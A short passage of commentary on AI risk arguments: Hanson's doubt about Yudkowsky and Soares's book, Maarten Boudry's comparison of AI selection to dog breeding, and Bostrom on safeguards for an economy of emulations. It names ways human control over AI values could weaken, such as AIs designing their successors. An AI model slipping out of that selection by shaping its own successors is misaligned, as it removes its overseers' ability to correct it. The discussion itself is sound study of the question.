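Hanson's third doubt about Yudkowsky and Soares's book applies here, since he thinks people may have a long time to reward good behaviour. One of his readers supports this with a passage by Maarten Boudry about dogs. Most breeds are friendly because people decide which dogs have puppies, and a dog that bites somebody rarely has any. Boudry thinks AIs are still domesticated in this sense, because humans choose which ones to develop and release. That control could keep values from drifting far, but it would weaken if AIs took over the design of their successors, or if a firm that released a slightly worse-behaved AI could drive more careful rivals out of business.

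Bostrom likewise sees great value in making sure somebody could intervene if an economy of emulations began to go wrong. He also suggests giving the workers a way to end their lives if those lives became worse than death. Both safeguards would have to be in place early, because an owner whose profits depended on unhappy workers would have a strong reason to oppose them later.
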